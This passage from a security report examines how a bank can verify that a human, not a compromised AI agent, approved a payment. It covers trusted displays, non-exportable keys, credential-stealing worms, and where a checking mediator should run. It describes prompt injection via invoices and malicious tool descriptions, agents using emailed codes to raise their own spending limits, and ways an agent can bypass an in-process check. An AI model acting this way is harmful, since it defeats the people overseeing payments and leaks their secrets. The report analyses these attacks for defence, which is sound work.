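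The bank also has to know whose device it is, and attestation alone does not show that. The theorem does not cover this because its model contains only one person and one device. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest registering the device from a session that began before the agent could have taken control of the computer.

Condition (i) depends on a trusted display and a trusted input. A trusted display is a screen on which an attacker cannot show a false request or alter a real one. A trusted input is one that an attacker cannot operate or imitate, such as a physical button wired to protected hardware. An ordinary phone's touchscreen is not a trusted input, because software can tap and type on it through the accessibility functions that phone agents use.

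An employee can only signal "yes" to the device by pressing a button. What the employee has agreed to depends on what the employee saw, so a trusted button needs a trusted display. A trusted keypad doesn't need a trusted display if the employee types the whole order on it, because the order then comes directly from the employee.

### An employee who wants the agent to approve

The discussion so far has assumed that the employee is honest. Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a person who wants to hand approval over to the agent, perhaps out of laziness or to blame the agent later if something goes wrong.

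A person who can copy the key out of the device can give it to the agent, and the bank then cannot distinguish the agent's signatures from the person's. The researchers call a protocol weak if it is secure only when the person is honest, and strong if it is also secure when the person tries to delegate. A strong protocol requires a non-exportable key, and the bank needs attestation that the key is non-exportable.

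A strong protocol protects the bank in a dispute. If the payment to account B carries a valid approval, somebody pressed the button, perhaps without looking, so the employee cannot plausibly claim that the agent approved it alone. The model does not cover a person who builds a machine to press the button or lends the device to a colleague. Only a biometric check at every approval would prevent the lending.

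### Comparing the devices

The table summarises how Breckenridge and colleagues classify existing devices. "Strong" and "weak" have the meanings just given.

| Device or app | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Non-exportable key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
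| The same wallet with a key the user can recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes, if the phone's system is unmodified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| World app | Yes, for actions registered in advance | No | Yes, if the service requires it | Yes, if the service requires it | Neither |
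| Push-approval app | Yes (assumed) | Yes, with a biometric | No | Yes | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The Talisman receives the payment details from the service, shows them on its own screen and signs after the user enters a PIN on the device. Banks and other organisations issue it to their customers.

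The Ledger entries describe what the hardware could do, not what its current apps do. Most Ledger apps use keys that the owner can restore from a recovery phrase, which sensibly protects against losing cryptocurrency along with the device. But because the owner can also type the phrase into software that the agent controls, the same hardware gives weak assurance instead of strong. A trusted display also helps only if a person can understand what it shows, which was in doubt in the Bybit theft.

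Push-approval apps show a request on the phone and ask the user to accept it. The researchers examined Duo Mobile as the typical case. They could not inspect its code, so they assumed that it signs only what it displays. Even under that assumption, it failed. A new phone joins the account with an activation code that appears on the computer, so an agent that reads the code can register its own key. Duo also sends the service only an "allow" or "deny", with no proof that the service could show to anyone else. A service could do better by trusting Duo to check all this properly, but it could not verify that Duo did.

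The World app certifies that its user is a distinct human being, but this does not show that the user approved a particular payment. The user normally confirms with a tap, which software can imitate, and the description the app shows may come from the agent's own machine.

One-time codes are the weakest method. A code from an authenticator app is valid for any action during a short period, so it doesn't show whether the person approved account A or account B. The app calculates its codes from a secret that the user scans from the computer's screen during set-up, and an agent that sees the secret can calculate the same codes. Emailed codes are worse if the agent can read the inbox, and Breckenridge and colleagues found that AI agents often used emailed passcodes to raise their own spending limits.

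### What a touch on a screenless key proves

Screenless security keys, such as the YubiKey, are small devices that plug into a computer and sign when someone touches them. They are good at protecting logins. The private key cannot leave the device, the manufacturer attests the device, and software cannot imitate the touch. Suppose the bank asks for such a touch before it pays the invoice.

1. The Mac's screen shows "Pay 4,800 euros to account A? Touch your key."
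2. The attacker, who controls the Mac, sends the key a request to sign the order for account B.
3. The employee reads the screen carefully, finds the right account number and touches the key.
4. The key signs, and the bank verifies the signature and pays account B.

The bank learns that a genuine, registered key signed this order and that somebody touched the key. An attacker in another country cannot get that signature unless someone in the office touches the key, and if every signature needs its own touch, the agent cannot make fifty payments overnight with nobody there to touch the key.

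But the touch does not show that the employee saw account B. The Mac could even have presented the request as a login, and the employee would not have known that a payment was involved. In the notation above, a button without a trusted display leaves both channels between person and device insecure, so condition (i) fails even though the key meets condition (ii).

The fingerprint sensor on the Mac has the same weakness, because macOS draws the prompt that the employee reads.

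### How Countersign uses a phone

Countersign moves the approval to a phone, which most employees already have. The bank sends the order to the app, which displays it, and the employee approves with a fingerprint or face. A key in the phone's protected hardware then signs the exact text on the screen, and the bank checks that the text matches the order it is about to pay. The approval logic takes only about 800 lines of code for the server and 150 for each phone app.

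The phone's display is only as trustworthy as its operating system, because no protected hardware draws the approval screen. Countersign therefore relies on attestation that the app is genuine and on an unmodified operating system. Another app could still try to draw a false request over the real one. On Android, Countersign blocks overlays and checks that nothing is covering its window when the employee approves. iOS does not let one app draw over another. Other software might still be able to read the screen, but its contents do not need to be secret.

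Countersign uses a biometric because the sensor sends its reading to protected hardware, not to the app. The hardware confirms that the finger or face matched but, as with the Mac, has no information about what was on the screen.

On Android, the signing key's certificate shows the bank that the hardware requires a biometric every time the key is used. The bank also gets a Play Integrity verdict on the app and the device. On an iPhone, Countersign uses the two-key arrangement described earlier, in which the App Attest key vouches for a second Secure Enclave key that requires Face ID and signs the payments. But the bank has to rely on the app's claim that the second key requires Face ID. Someone who controlled iOS during enrolment could presumably have the App Attest key vouch for a key without that requirement, and the bank couldn't tell the difference.

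If an attacker takes over the operating system of either kind of phone after enrolment, the phone can show account A while its hardware signs for account B. The signature then proves no more than one from a screenless key. Countersign still makes the attack harder, because an attacker who controls the office Mac must also compromise the phone and wait for the employee to approve something.

An employee who loses the phone has to enrol a replacement, because a strong protocol cannot let them keep a copy of the key. The prototype has no recovery procedure. A bank that lets customers recover access by text message would bring back one of the weakest methods in the table.

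### Android Protected Confirmation

Android once had a feature, Android Protected Confirmation, that removed most of this dependence on the operating system. Google introduced it in 2018, first on the Pixel 3. When an app asked for a confirmation, the phone passed control to a small program outside Android, which displayed the text and waited for the user's answer. Danisevskis (2018), in *Android Protected Confirmation*, described it as the first major mobile interface of its kind. The Royal Bank of Canada was among the partners planning to use it, for transfers between people. Insulet had tried it in a test environment to confirm insulin doses.

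The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a design with two parts, both in the phone's trusted execution environment. One displays the message and issues a token when the user confirms it. The other holds a signing key that works only with such a token. The manufacturer has to ensure that, while the prompt is showing, even the core of the operating system cannot change the screen, fake the user's input or separate the answer from the message. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*, a phone that can't meet these requirements can't offer the feature.

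A payment of the invoice would go as follows.

1. The bank sends a fresh random value to the app.
2. The app asks for a confirmation of the text "Pay 4,800 euros to account A?" and attaches the random value.
3. The protected program shows the text, and the employee confirms it.
4. The key signs the displayed text together with the random value.
5. The bank checks the signature, the random value, the certificate that limits the key to confirmed messages, and the text.

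The last check is easy to get wrong. An app can attach extra data that the user never sees, and the key signs that too. If the bank took the account number from the extra data, an attacker could show account A and attach account B. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the user has confirmed only the displayed text. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the service generate the sentence itself and compare it with the one the user confirmed.

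Few phones ever had Android Protected Confirmation. In January 2024, Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that Google was considering withdrawing it and that it had barely spread beyond Google's own Pixel phones. *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* gives two reasons for deprecating the feature. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display code for the protected environment, and few app developers used the feature. The note, a change to Android's source code that is also in the code archive of OmniROM, a community version of Android, recommends keys that require the user to authenticate, though it describes them as "less secure than Trusted UI".

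OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records that developers later removed the deprecation warning from part of the code because they had added it by mistake, and Google's reference page, last updated in February 2026, still explains how to use the feature. Breckenridge and colleagues still regard it as deprecated and did not build on it. They ask Google to bring it back and Apple to offer an equivalent. With such a feature, Countersign could show the employee the right account number even if an attacker controlled the phone's operating system.

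### What if the person doesn't read it?

All these protocols can prove that a person saw a request and approved it, but not that the person paid attention. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave attention aside, although human approval may not be worth having without it.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the request matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

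| What the person saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the action's overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

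A trusted display of a payment order corresponds roughly to the second row, where people still approved 43.3% of the forbidden actions. Seeing the instructions and the history helped. The further gain from stating the overall effect is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 more. Office staff might do worse than these volunteers, because people who almost never see a bad request have less reason to look for one.

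Some forbidden actions look harmless even to an attentive reader. In one of the study's scenarios, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices, but hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into the report. The approval request then lists the right auditor and an ordinary file, and a trusted display would show both correctly. The payment to account B is a simpler case because the error is in the order itself.

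People are less likely to read approval requests carefully when the requests are frequent. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Some people turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts did not make clear what a command would do.

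The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for 84% fewer approvals when it ran in a sandbox, a restricted area where it could act freely. A sandbox does not help with a bank transfer, which has to take effect outside it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the main alternative in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that the user has little or no control over.

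Prompting people less often also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

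People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. The group let through 148 of a possible 245 unwanted actions, and in 133 of those cases a person had been asked and said yes. A cryptographic proof of approval would have been valid in all 133 cases.

These results are a reason to reserve human approval for the few payments that fixed rules cannot settle. If the company has committed to an account number before the agent opens the invoice, the mediator can compare the digits, and its accuracy won't fall with repetition. A person is more useful when a supplier is new or says it has changed banks.

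Even then, the employee needs something reliable to compare the display with. Suppose the phone correctly shows 4,800 euros to account B, and the employee looks up the supplier's account number on the compromised Mac before approving. The attacker can show account B there too, so the two numbers will match.

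## What is lost when a deployment is software-only?

An attacker who controls the company's Mac can show the employee a false account number whether the payment key is in the Secure Enclave or in an ordinary file. A misleading invoice works equally well in either case. The two profiles differ in whether the attacker can take the key off the Mac, how long the attacker can use it, and how much the bank can find out.

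### Five attackers and two profiles

The table compares two versions of the office. In the software-only version, the payment key is in a file under the agent's user account. In the hardware-rooted version, a Secure Enclave or TPM created the key, and the bank has evidence of this. In both, the mediator is an ordinary program, and signing requires no fingerprint so that the agent can pay invoices overnight. "After clean-up" means the company has removed the attacker from the machine but has not yet told the bank to stop accepting the key.

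| Attacker | Profile | Can the attacker copy the key? | Misuse it during the attack? | Misuse it after clean-up? | Could the bank tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text injected into an invoice | Software-only | Yes, if the agent can read the file | Yes, unless the mediator refuses | Yes, with a copy | No |
| Text injected into an invoice | Hardware-rooted | No | Yes, unless the mediator refuses | No | No |
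| Another program run by the same user | Software-only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another program run by the same user | Hardware-rooted | No | Often | Only with stored signatures or tokens | Rarely |
| Administrator or kernel-level attacker | Software-only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Administrator or kernel-level attacker | Hardware-rooted | No, unless the chip has a flaw | Yes | Only with stored signatures or tokens | Sometimes, from start-up measurements or security settings |
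| Thief of a disk or backup | Software-only | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | Yes, from any computer | Yes | No |
| Thief of a disk or backup | Hardware-rooted | Only in a wrapped form that no other device can open | No | No | There is no misuse to detect |
| Operator who misreports what ran | Software-only | The operator already has it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operator who misreports what ran | Hardware-rooted | No | Yes | Yes, because the operator keeps the device | It can learn which software started, but not whether a record is true |

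Whether the "often" in the fourth row applies depends on the operating system. macOS tries to limit which app may use a keychain item, but Windows can be more permissive. *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence* describes a script that ran in a normal user session without administrator rights, loaded a hardware-bound login key and signed arbitrary data with it. In Ganesan's design, the key-holding service would refuse requests from any program it had not launched itself. He concedes that most desktop systems cannot attest which program asked for a signature, and that an administrator could defeat his check.

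Like Sambrook and Sovio, he excludes attackers who control the kernel, the core of the operating system, from his threat model. The "no" in the sixth row is therefore based on the chip's isolation, not on either design.

A Mac's hardware also gives the software-only company some protection against disk theft. Apple ties the internal drive's encryption to the chip's unique ID, so a thief who moves the drive to another Mac cannot read the key file. Drives connected over USB lack this protection, so anyone who steals an unencrypted backup on a USB drive can read the key.

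The operator in the last two rows is the company itself. After a disputed payment, it might tell an auditor that the approved mediator checked the order when an altered version did. In a software-only deployment, the company can produce any signed record it likes. Measurements from a TPM would limit what the company could falsely claim, if they cover the mediator.

### A compromise that lasts 56 hours

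Suppose the Mac is on only from 9:00 to 17:00 each day. Malware reaches it at 9:00 on Monday, and the company wipes it at 17:00 on Wednesday, 56 hours later. The company doesn't think to ask the bank to revoke the payment key until 9:00 the following Monday.

| Time | Attacker who copied a software key | Attacker who can only use the key through the Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Copies the key and can sign from any computer | Can request signatures |
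| Monday and Tuesday nights | Keeps signing | Cannot sign while the Mac is off |
| Wednesday, 17:00 | Keeps signing | Loses access |
| Next Monday, 9:00 | The bank refuses further signatures | Already has no access |
| Total time with use of the key | 168 hours | 24 hours |

For the copied key, the exposure is

*E* = *t*(revoked) − *t*(copied)

and the clean-up does not appear in the formula. For the non-exportable key, the exposure is the time during which the attacker controls the Mac and the Mac is on, here three working days of eight hours.

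Prompt revocation would narrow the gap. If the company had called the bank at 17:00 on Wednesday, the copied key would have worked for 56 hours instead of 168. But people often fail to revoke credentials at all. GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches for leaked credentials, retested ones it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Signing a single payment of 4,800 euros takes about a second, so even 24 hours of exposure is ample. The shorter exposure matters more when something limits how fast the attacker can steal. If the bank allows 10,000 euros in any 24-hour period, the attacker can steal up to 70,000 euros with the copied key and up to 30,000 with the non-exportable key.

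### What the attacker can keep

These figures for the non-exportable key assume that the attacker takes away nothing useful. However, some signatures retain their value after the clean-up.

The IETF's *RFC 9449* addresses this problem for access tokens, the strings that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of a password. Normally, anyone who holds a token can use it. The standard defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties the token to a key. With every request, the program sends a new signed statement, called a proof, that gives the web address, the type of request and the time. Someone who steals the token can't use it without a proof signed with the right key.

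The machine that signs the proof also supplies the time, so an attacker who controls it can prepare proofs dated next week. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and uses them elsewhere to get around the bank's audit controls. The same method would work on payment orders if the bank checked only the date. The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested took 341 milliseconds per signature, so an attacker with 24 hours of access could collect about 250,000 signed orders with future dates.

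The bank can fix this by issuing an unpredictable nonce and requiring it in every order. An attacker cannot prepare an order containing a nonce the bank has not yet chosen. If each nonce lasts five minutes, the last stored order stops working at 17:05 on Wednesday.

An attacker can also exchange a signed statement for longer-lasting access. In the Windows attack, the script had the hardware key sign a login statement valid for only five minutes. The attacker's own computer then exchanged the statement for a renewable login token that lasted 90 days. If the malware does this at 16:55 on Wednesday, the 56-hour compromise gives the attacker three months of access, although the key never left the chip. The company therefore has to clean the machine and end all existing sessions. It should also check for keys it did not register, because code on the machine may be able to get the service to tie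 new tokens to the attacker's own key.

Malware may survive the clean-up. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a worm that spread in February 2026 and installed a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer works on code. The hook could download the worm again. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that another worm, in May, added itself to the start-up of the coding agent Claude Code and ran a program that watched for new GitHub tokens. A developer who replaced a stolen token before removing that program would have given the attackers the replacement. A new non-exportable key would not leak in this way, though the malware could still use it.

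### Records with false dates

An attacker can also backdate entries in the company's log of past actions. The Enclave cannot check the date in an entry it signs, so an attacker who has access on Wednesday can sign an entry stating that the mediator checked an order for account A at 15:00 last Friday. Someone with a copy of a software key can do this at any time, even after the bank has revoked the key. Once the theft is known, no one can tell forged entries from genuine ones from the signatures alone, so years of genuine records come into doubt.

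Ganesan proposes linking the entries by hashes, much as a TPM register links measurements. Under this proposal, the program regularly registers the latest hash with a public log that someone else runs, and the log returns a receipt. If the program registers the hash for the first 500 entries on Friday evening, nobody can later change one of those entries, or insert another among them, and still match the registered hash. With hourly registration, an attacker who arrives on Monday can rewrite at most the last hour of entries made before the attack, but can still add false entries from then on.

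This protection comes from the outsider's clock, so software-only and hardware-rooted deployments can both have it, but only if someone adds it. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps its keys in a keystore but writes an ordinary application log without linked hashes or signed entries. Ganesan would also replace the record-signing key at regular intervals, using a method that prevents anyone who steals the current key from signing for earlier periods.

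### How often attackers steal keys

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The code searched developers' machines for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. Ganesan reports that the attack stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines.

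Both numbers come from GitGuardian (2025), which listed 1,346 repositories with the attackers' naming pattern and found at least one secret in 1,079 of them, for a total of 2,349 distinct secrets. It treats each of these repositories as one compromised system. The machine count is an estimate because one machine could have produced several repositories.

About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, without needing further access to the original machines. This exposed another 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid.

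About 85% of the infected systems ran macOS. Most of those Macs probably had a Secure Enclave, but it could not protect tokens that developers' tools kept in files and environment variables. The malware also tried to use installed AI tools to search for secrets. It targeted these tools on 366 systems, but a tool wrote the requested list on only 95. GitGuardian thinks many of the tools refused.

One victim of the Nx attack lost control of its whole cloud environment within 72 hours. The Hacker News (2026), quoting a Google report, reports that intruders used a developer's stolen GitHub token to create an administrator role in the company's Amazon cloud, copied its files and destroyed data in its live systems. Wiz, a cloud security company, says they first used a legitimate tool to extract more secrets from the company's build system.

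The thefts continued through 2026, mainly with variants of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals npm tokens and uses them to publish infected versions of the victims' packages.

- In August, a variant called Chaindrop infected 444 packages with more than two billion downloads a month between them, according to ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud*.
- In September, The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that the worm searched 469 places, including the settings of AI tools.
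- In October, it turned up in a package from Tensorlake, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

Some of this malware combines the first two attackers in the table. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes how the February worm added a false tool server to the settings of five coding assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, whose descriptions contained instructions to read SSH keys and cloud credentials and save them in a folder for later collection. On a developer's machine, the worm sent off cryptocurrency keys within seconds and began its deeper search 48 to 96 hours after infection. Wiping each machine after 56 hours might have prevented some of the deeper searches, but not the theft of the cryptocurrency keys.

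Attackers also use agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal who used a team of agents to do this. Revoking stolen keys once a week would be far too slow against such an attack.

### What is in the configuration files

Many secrets leak without malware because developers publish them by mistake. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Among them were 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were confirmed as valid. GitGuardian partly blames the setup instructions, which often involve pasting keys into these files.

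In data stolen by the second Shai-Hulud worm, GitGuardian counted 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places across 6,943 compromised machines. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so deleting it from one file would rarely have been enough. About 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers.

A security chip could not have made most of these secrets impossible to copy. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google API keys (19.2%) and database connection strings (14%) as the most common types of valid secrets in agent configuration files. A program uses an API key or a database password by sending the secret itself to the service, so the secret has to pass through ordinary memory. Hardware could encrypt it on disk but would have to release it for every use. A non-exportable key helps only if the service accepts signatures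 instead, as the bank in the example does.

### The M5 kernel exploit

A kernel-level attack is a realistic threat even on a new Mac. In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of memory corruption in the macOS kernel on Apple's M5 chip. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account, uses only normal system calls and ends with a root shell, a command line with full administrator powers. A malicious package that a developer installs could start such an attack.

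The M5 has a defence against this kind of exploit called Memory Integrity Enforcement, which took Apple five years to build and uses hardware to detect when software misuses memory. Calif's exploit gets past it with two vulnerabilities and several other techniques. Its researchers found the bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped with both. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past the new defence still required human expertise.

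In *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) announced on July 27 that Apple's fixes were available in macOS 26.6. That was 87 days after the exploit first worked. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* credits Calif with several reports, some of them jointly with Claude and Anthropic's researchers.

During those 87 days, anyone else who found the same bugs and could run a program on the company's Mac could have copied a payment key from a file. If the key had been in the Secure Enclave, the intruder would have had to stay on the Mac and request signatures there. The exploit gives control of the main processor, and Calif's account describes no attack on the Enclave. The exploit is therefore good evidence that macOS can be compromised without the Enclave being compromised too, but it did not test how well the Enclave would resist an attacker who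 then targeted it.

### Why software cannot prove its own state

Suppose the software-only company wants to show the bank that its Mac runs the approved mediator. The bank might send a random value *n* and ask for *H*(*n* ‖ program), the hash of *n* joined to the mediator's complete code. Nobody can calculate this hash before *n* arrives, but an attacker who has replaced the mediator can keep a copy of the original, hash it with *n* and return the right answer.

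Requiring a signature on the answer doesn't help, because the signing key is in the Mac's memory, where the kernel-level attacker can read it. Timing the reply wouldn't help the bank either. Normal variation in internet delays would hide the slight extra time a false mediator might need, and the attacker could do the calculation on a faster machine.

All these attempts fail because the bank receives only messages, and an attacker who can read everything the honest program knows can write a program that sends the same ones. Breckenridge and colleagues use the same kind of copying to prove that an agent can imitate a human approver. A security chip changes this because it holds a secret that the attacker cannot read and comes with a manufacturer's certificate that the secret is in a chip.

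An emulated TPM or HSM accepts the same commands as a real one but lacks its hardware protection. If the mediator marks a key as non-exportable, the emulator will reject commands to export it. But only software enforces that restriction, and an administrator can read the key directly from the emulator's files or memory.

An employee can log in to Windows the same way whether hardware or only software protects the login. Synacktiv's *WHFB and Entra ID* explains that on a PC with a TPM, only a private key in the TPM can decrypt the session key that signs login requests. On a PC without a TPM, Windows decrypts the session key with a software function.

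Web browsers offer intermediate protection by storing keys that a web page can use but not read. InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* points out that an attacker who gets a script into the page can call the browser's signing function without extracting the key. Attackers can misuse a hardware key in a similar way, but one who controls the operating system could presumably also extract the browser's key.

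### The case for software-only protection

A key file in the agent's own account is the weakest form of the software-only profile, and the company can do much better without special hardware. It can run the mediator under a separate user account and let only that account read the key. Then neither an agent that obeys injected text nor another program that the employee runs can open the file. This changes "yes" to "no" in the copying column for the first two attackers. A kernel exploit like Calif's would undo the separation, because an administrator can read every account's files.

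Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from copying. If the bank issues the mediator a new credential every 15 minutes, a copy taken just before the clean-up on Wednesday will expire by 17:15. The exposure falls from 168 hours to a little over 56, without anyone having to revoke a credential.

The mediator still needs a way to obtain the next credential. If it uses a long-lived token on the same disk, the attacker will copy that token instead. The Nx victim's cloud had this weakness. Its GitHub account could obtain temporary Amazon credentials without a permanent Amazon password, but a stolen GitHub token was enough to start the process. An employee could instead renew the mediator's access every morning from a separate phone. A non-exportable key also protects this first credential well, so short-lived credentials and hardware work well together.

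RFC 9449, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, is the strongest statement of the server-side approach. Their standard does not require hardware, though they do not argue against it. It relies on the service to refuse repeated proofs, issue nonces and keep tokens short-lived. These measures defeat someone who has stolen only a token, which is a common kind of theft.

According to the DPoP standard, its security guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can run code inside the client, but a non-exportable key at least prevents the attacker from taking the key and making proofs elsewhere. A DPoP proof covers the web address and type of request, but not the contents, so an attacker who could change the request could replace account A with account B and the proof would remain valid. The IETF left the contents out to keep the method simple and relies on the encrypted connection to protect them, which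 cannot help if the attacker changes the request before it enters the connection.

Short-lived credentials did not stop attackers from publishing 84 malicious versions of 42 JavaScript packages in the TanStack family in May 2026. TanStack used "trusted publishing", in which the build system proves its identity to npm and receives a publishing token that soon expires. TanStack said that nobody had stolen an npm token. The attackers ran their own code inside the build system and used its identity to obtain a fresh token. The malicious packages also carried valid provenance, a signed statement of which build process had produced them.

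Short-lived tokens left the attackers with no credential they could use later, but did not prevent misuse during the break-in. Hardware would probably have done no better, because if the build system had been able to use a signing key in an HSM, the attackers' code could have requested signatures too. The provenance also shows that a signed statement can correctly identify the build process even when the resulting software is compromised.

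Sambrook and Sovio go further than this evidence supports when they write that "no software-only architecture can eliminate this structural exposure", meaning a key in memory that software can read. They are right about many password vaults, which deliver the key to the program that needs it. But the company could use a remote service that signs orders and never sends out the key. The key would still be in some machine's memory, but that machine would not run an agent that reads strangers' invoices. Many such services keep their keys in HSMs, and a deployment that relies on one of those is no longer software-only.

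Remote custody has the same starting problem as short-lived credentials, since the mediator needs a credential to call the service. ITPro lists access tokens for HashiCorp Vault, a popular system for storing secrets, among what Chaindrop stole. However, a remote service can read the whole order and refuse to sign if the account is not on the approved list, which the Secure Enclave cannot do for outside developers.

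Many failures come from mistakes in what an agent is allowed to do, which hardware does not correct. Ganesan estimates how his design would have handled five real incidents. Only two of his explanations, for the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, depend on keys that attackers cannot copy or use elsewhere, and for the worm he also relies on a person approving every publication. In the other three, the remedies are narrower permissions, checks outside the agent, and keeping secrets out of its environment. The estimates are his own judgments about a design he has not fully built, but they fit the TanStack case.

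The most effective protection for the 4,800-euro invoice might be for the bank to pay only accounts on a list, which the company can add to only by visiting a branch. Of the attackers in the table, only a dishonest operator could then get a payment to account B through, by visiting the branch. This is true even if the key is in a plain text file. Without such a list, a company with its key in the Secure Enclave could still lose the money. But the list covers only payments through that bank. If the same agent also signs contracts or software releases, their recipients have no list to check, and a software-only company cannot give them reliable evidence of which program requested the signature.

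## Where should the program that checks the actions run?

The mediator determines whether an order for account B gets signed. An attacker who can change or bypass the mediator can get orders signed without stealing the key.

Computer security has had a standard for such programs since 1972, when James P. Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote *Security Engineering*) described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the part of a system that enforces its access rules. It has to meet three requirements:

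- Every relevant access goes through it.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small and well specified enough for people to analyse.

Saltzer and Schroeder included the first requirement in their 1975 design principles as "complete mediation". *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also requires checking again at each access, because the facts may have changed. If the company removes a supplier from its list at 10:00, a mediator that approved an order at 9:55 must not send it at 10:05.

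### Protecting the key does not protect the check

The Secure Enclave is close to a reference monitor for the payment key. Every use of the key goes through the Enclave, and malware on the main processor cannot change the code that handles the key. But the company wants to protect its money, and the Enclave has no rule about where money may go.

The mediator compares the account number in the order with the supplier's real one. An attacker who gains administrator rights on the Mac can edit the mediator's code so that this comparison always succeeds, and can also bypass macOS's check on which program may use the key.

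Adding account B to the supplier list has the same effect. The Enclave protects only the key, so the company has to protect the list and the code by other means.

### Four places for the mediator

The easiest arrangement is to build the checking program into the agent's own process as a library. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows three ways to bypass such a library. The agent's program can leave out the call to the library, replace the checking function with one that does nothing, or change the verdict from "refused" to "allowed" after the check has run. All three work without exploiting a bug, because the library and the agent share the same memory and privileges.

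Son's examples assume that the agent can run its own code, as coding agents do. An office agent with a fixed set of tools, such as "read file" and "pay invoice", could not rewrite the library just by obeying the white text in an invoice. But any flaw that let an attacker run code in the process would let them rewrite the library. They could also skip the mediator and ask the Enclave for a signature directly.

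The company can instead run the mediator as a separate system service under its own user account, with the key in the Secure Enclave. The agent submits an order and gets back an acceptance or a refusal. If the company has set the permissions correctly, the operating system stops the agent from changing the service's code, supplier list or wrapped key. An administrator or a kernel-level attacker can still change them. The Enclave stops either of them from extracting the key, but only macOS protects the check itself.

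If the check runs on the bank's server, nothing that happens on the Mac can alter it, but the bank's staff or an intruder in the bank's systems can. Every transfer from the account passes through the bank, whether it starts with the agent or on the web-banking page, so a rule attached to the account also covers routes that the company has forgotten. This works only if the bank attaches the rule to the account itself, not just to the interface that agents use.

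The weak point there is the list of payees. If a web-banking login is enough to add a payee, an attacker with the saved password can add account B and then pay it. The bank also sees only the payment order and the list, not the invoice or the purchase order, so it cannot tell whether the company owes anyone 4,800 euros.

The last option is to run the mediator in an attested trusted execution environment, probably on a rented server, since Apple doesn't let outside developers load code into the Secure Enclave. The mediator creates its key inside the protected area, and the bank registers the key only after checking evidence of which program holds it. The server's administrator can switch the mediator off but cannot read the key, and loading a different program would change the measurement. The bank must still trust the hardware's maker and whoever approves new versions of the mediator, and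 physical attacks on server hardware can defeat the isolation.

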